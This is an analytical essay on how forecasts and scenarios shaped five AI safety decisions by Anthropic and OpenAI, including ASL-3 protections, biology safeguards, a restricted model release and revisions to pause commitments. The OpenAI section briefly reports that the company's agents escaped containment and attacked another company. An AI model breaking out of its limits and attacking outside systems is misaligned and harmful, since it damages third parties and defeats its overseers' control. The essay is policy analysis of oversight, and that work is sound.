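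In a tabletop exercise, participants rehearse a scenario by playing company leaders, officials or rivals and responding as an organiser reveals new events. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran one on AI security incidents with companies that included Microsoft and OpenAI. That exercise and a second one led to a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about such incidents. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while it was writing *AI 2027*. Exercises are good at exposing practical problems, but they are weak evidence about what will happen because the players and the organiser invent the events. No developer appears to have published the results of an exercise about its own releases.

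### Five decisions and a test for influence

A scenario or forecast influenced a decision if somebody wrote it down before the decision, it called for a particular action, and the company then did something different from its default. Nobody can observe the default directly, so the best substitutes are what the company did with its previous model and what its own rules required at the time.

| Decision | Written beforehand | Main driver | Influence of the scenario or forecast |
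|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | A forecast three months earlier | Forecast for the preparation, test results for the activation | Clear |
| OpenAI treats models as High in biology, from July 2025 | Forecasts about one and five months earlier | Forecast and test results | Probable |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No public rule or forecast that called for it | Test results | Not shown |
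| OpenAI pauses some training, 2026 | A rule for the Critical threshold | An incident and test results | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | An exception for careless rivals | Expected competition | Clear, but it loosened the policy |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic judged that the model didn't need these protections, but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model might.

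Anthropic based this forecast on mixed test results. In one trial, people had 12 hours to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's staff averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic had set an average of 80% as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. The model roughly doubled people's scores, less than the 2.8-fold increase Anthropic considered acceptable. On long virology tasks, however, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic could rule the threshold out below 50% and would consider it reached above 80%, and the range between worked much like a safety buffer.

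After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice in running them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers and the other ASL-3 protections in place. According to the same paper, the protections include more than 100 security controls, some of which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft.

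By then the test results also justified ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that in internal tests Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections for any model that it could not show was well below the threshold. Opus 4 would therefore have needed ASL-3 even without a forecast, though Anthropic allowed temporary measures at the time until ASL-3 was ready. The forecast mainly affected timing. Anthropic started work on the protections before its policy required them, so they were in place on launch day.

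Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the approaching launch influenced the requirement as well as the work to meet it.

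### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published on 18 June, said the company expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of the o3 model to reach it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). Neither statement gave a date or a probability.

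In its June post, OpenAI linked the forecast to action. It didn't think it acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already put a first version of them on o3, although its framework required them only for models that reached the High threshold and o3 was below it. Monitors watched all products that used its leading models, blocked suspicious answers and passed some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI used the experience to fix problems in the systems and in the human reviews.

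In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. It chose that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product had crossed the threshold. The precaution has become routine, and OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" the launch of *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* as High in the accompanying document, though the model outscored GPT-5.5 by 63.2% to 55.8% on a test about real laboratory protocols.

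The June forecast is weak evidence of foresight because it came only a month before the event. OpenAI may already have had test results for the agent, in which case the forecast was partly a report of those results. The statement from early in the year is better evidence, since it left about five months to prepare. Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May, and it says its policy encouraged other developers to adopt similar biological safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's preparation came from its forecast and how much from a wish not to look less careful than a rival.

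### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, instead of releasing it to all its customers as it usually does with a new model. It wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

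Anthropic said it restricted the model because tests showed it could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Its safety policy did not require the restriction, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that earlier versions of the policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment. The February 2026 rewrite, published about six weeks before the Mythos announcement, removed that listing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

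This is the clearest departure from a normal release among the five decisions, but there is no public evidence that a scenario or forecast led to it. Anthropic must have done some planning, since recruiting partners takes time. That planning could have begun months earlier because Anthropic expected such a model, or only when the first results came in. Either way, a company can respond sensibly to a danger its published policy doesn't cover, so the policy's list of thresholds is an incomplete guide to what the company will do.

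### OpenAI's training pause

The break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's cybersecurity test results, both in the summer of 2026, led OpenAI to halt one stage of training for two weeks and delay its largest planned run. OpenAI's disclosures don't show how much each event mattered. The break-in showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents, and the test results showed how much damage an agent might do if it escaped. Better monitoring and security would help with both problems.

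OpenAI did have a written plan for part of this. Under its framework, it must halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified good enough safeguards. The pause resembles that rule, but it covered only one stage of training and one future run rather than all development. OpenAI would probably have paused something even without the rule, because its agents had just attacked another company. The framework may have affected how much work OpenAI stopped and for how long, but only the company's internal records could show that.

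OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a scenario in which agents break out of a test and attack an outside company. A rehearsal in the spring might have saved time by showing how long engineers would need to move Astra's jobs to safer systems.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that commitment with modest commitments that Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do, promises that depend on what they do, and recommendations for the whole industry.

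Williams and Freund explain that the old commitment had an exception. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections, but it would also press the US government to regulate. Until the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

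Anthropic made this change because of a scenario it describes in the new policy, in which one developer pauses, others carry on without strong protections, and the least careful set the pace. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. The main driver was therefore competition that Anthropic expected, rather than a particular rival's release. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

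Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Federal politics had also moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. RAND calls the top level of its security scale "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

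Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that people easily got the impression it was binding. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the security those thresholds required in that time without something close to a pause, possibly one lasting years. He also thinks the old rules gave staff a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so serious.

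This forecast led Anthropic to change its promise, because it expected to need much stronger protections soon and didn't think it could build them. In 2025, it had started work on ASL-3 early because it expected to need it soon and could build it in time.

Critics think Anthropic gave up something valuable when it dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund worried at first that the company would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable as the company carries on would have much less effect. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs too. If competition is the problem, they say, Anthropic should campaign harder for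 regulation. It could also have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models.

Other critics object that a commitment Anthropic can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment, and some say Anthropic's employees had assured them it was binding. These critics also think Anthropic treats the political climate as fixed even though its own statements help shape it. Karnofsky replies that in today's politics, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money.

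Williams and Freund came to a more positive view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left that promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. They also value the new public risk reports, which cover some internal models as well as released ones.

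Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise is strongest for a close race with careless rivals, but the old exception already covered that. The argument is weaker in other situations, since the replacement leaves most of the judgement to Anthropic. The critics' argument depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise under pressure, and how quickly it replaced the promise suggests that it might not have. Anthropic can still choose to delay. It said in April that it might pause even where its policy didn't require it to, and in November it postponed a training run. But outsiders can no longer say in advance what should make Anthropic stop, or for how long.

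### What outsiders can't see

All five decisions became public because the companies announced them. A scenario that persuaded managers not to start a project, or a forecast that everybody ignored, would not appear in the public record. Companies also choose which forecasts to publish, and they have more reason to mention the ones that came before a successful precaution. The public record could therefore make scenario planning look more or less influential than it is.

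Karnofsky has written a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may adapt it for publication. It could supply the scenario missing from Anthropic's list, but for now nobody outside the company can check its conduct against the document.

The EU's AI Office is in a better position to judge, because under the Code companies must send it the results of their risk modelling, which has to build on the required scenarios, and explain how they decided to proceed with a model. By comparing successive reports from one company, officials could see whether a scenario ever led to a delay, a restriction or a new protection, or whether the company wrote its scenarios after it had decided.
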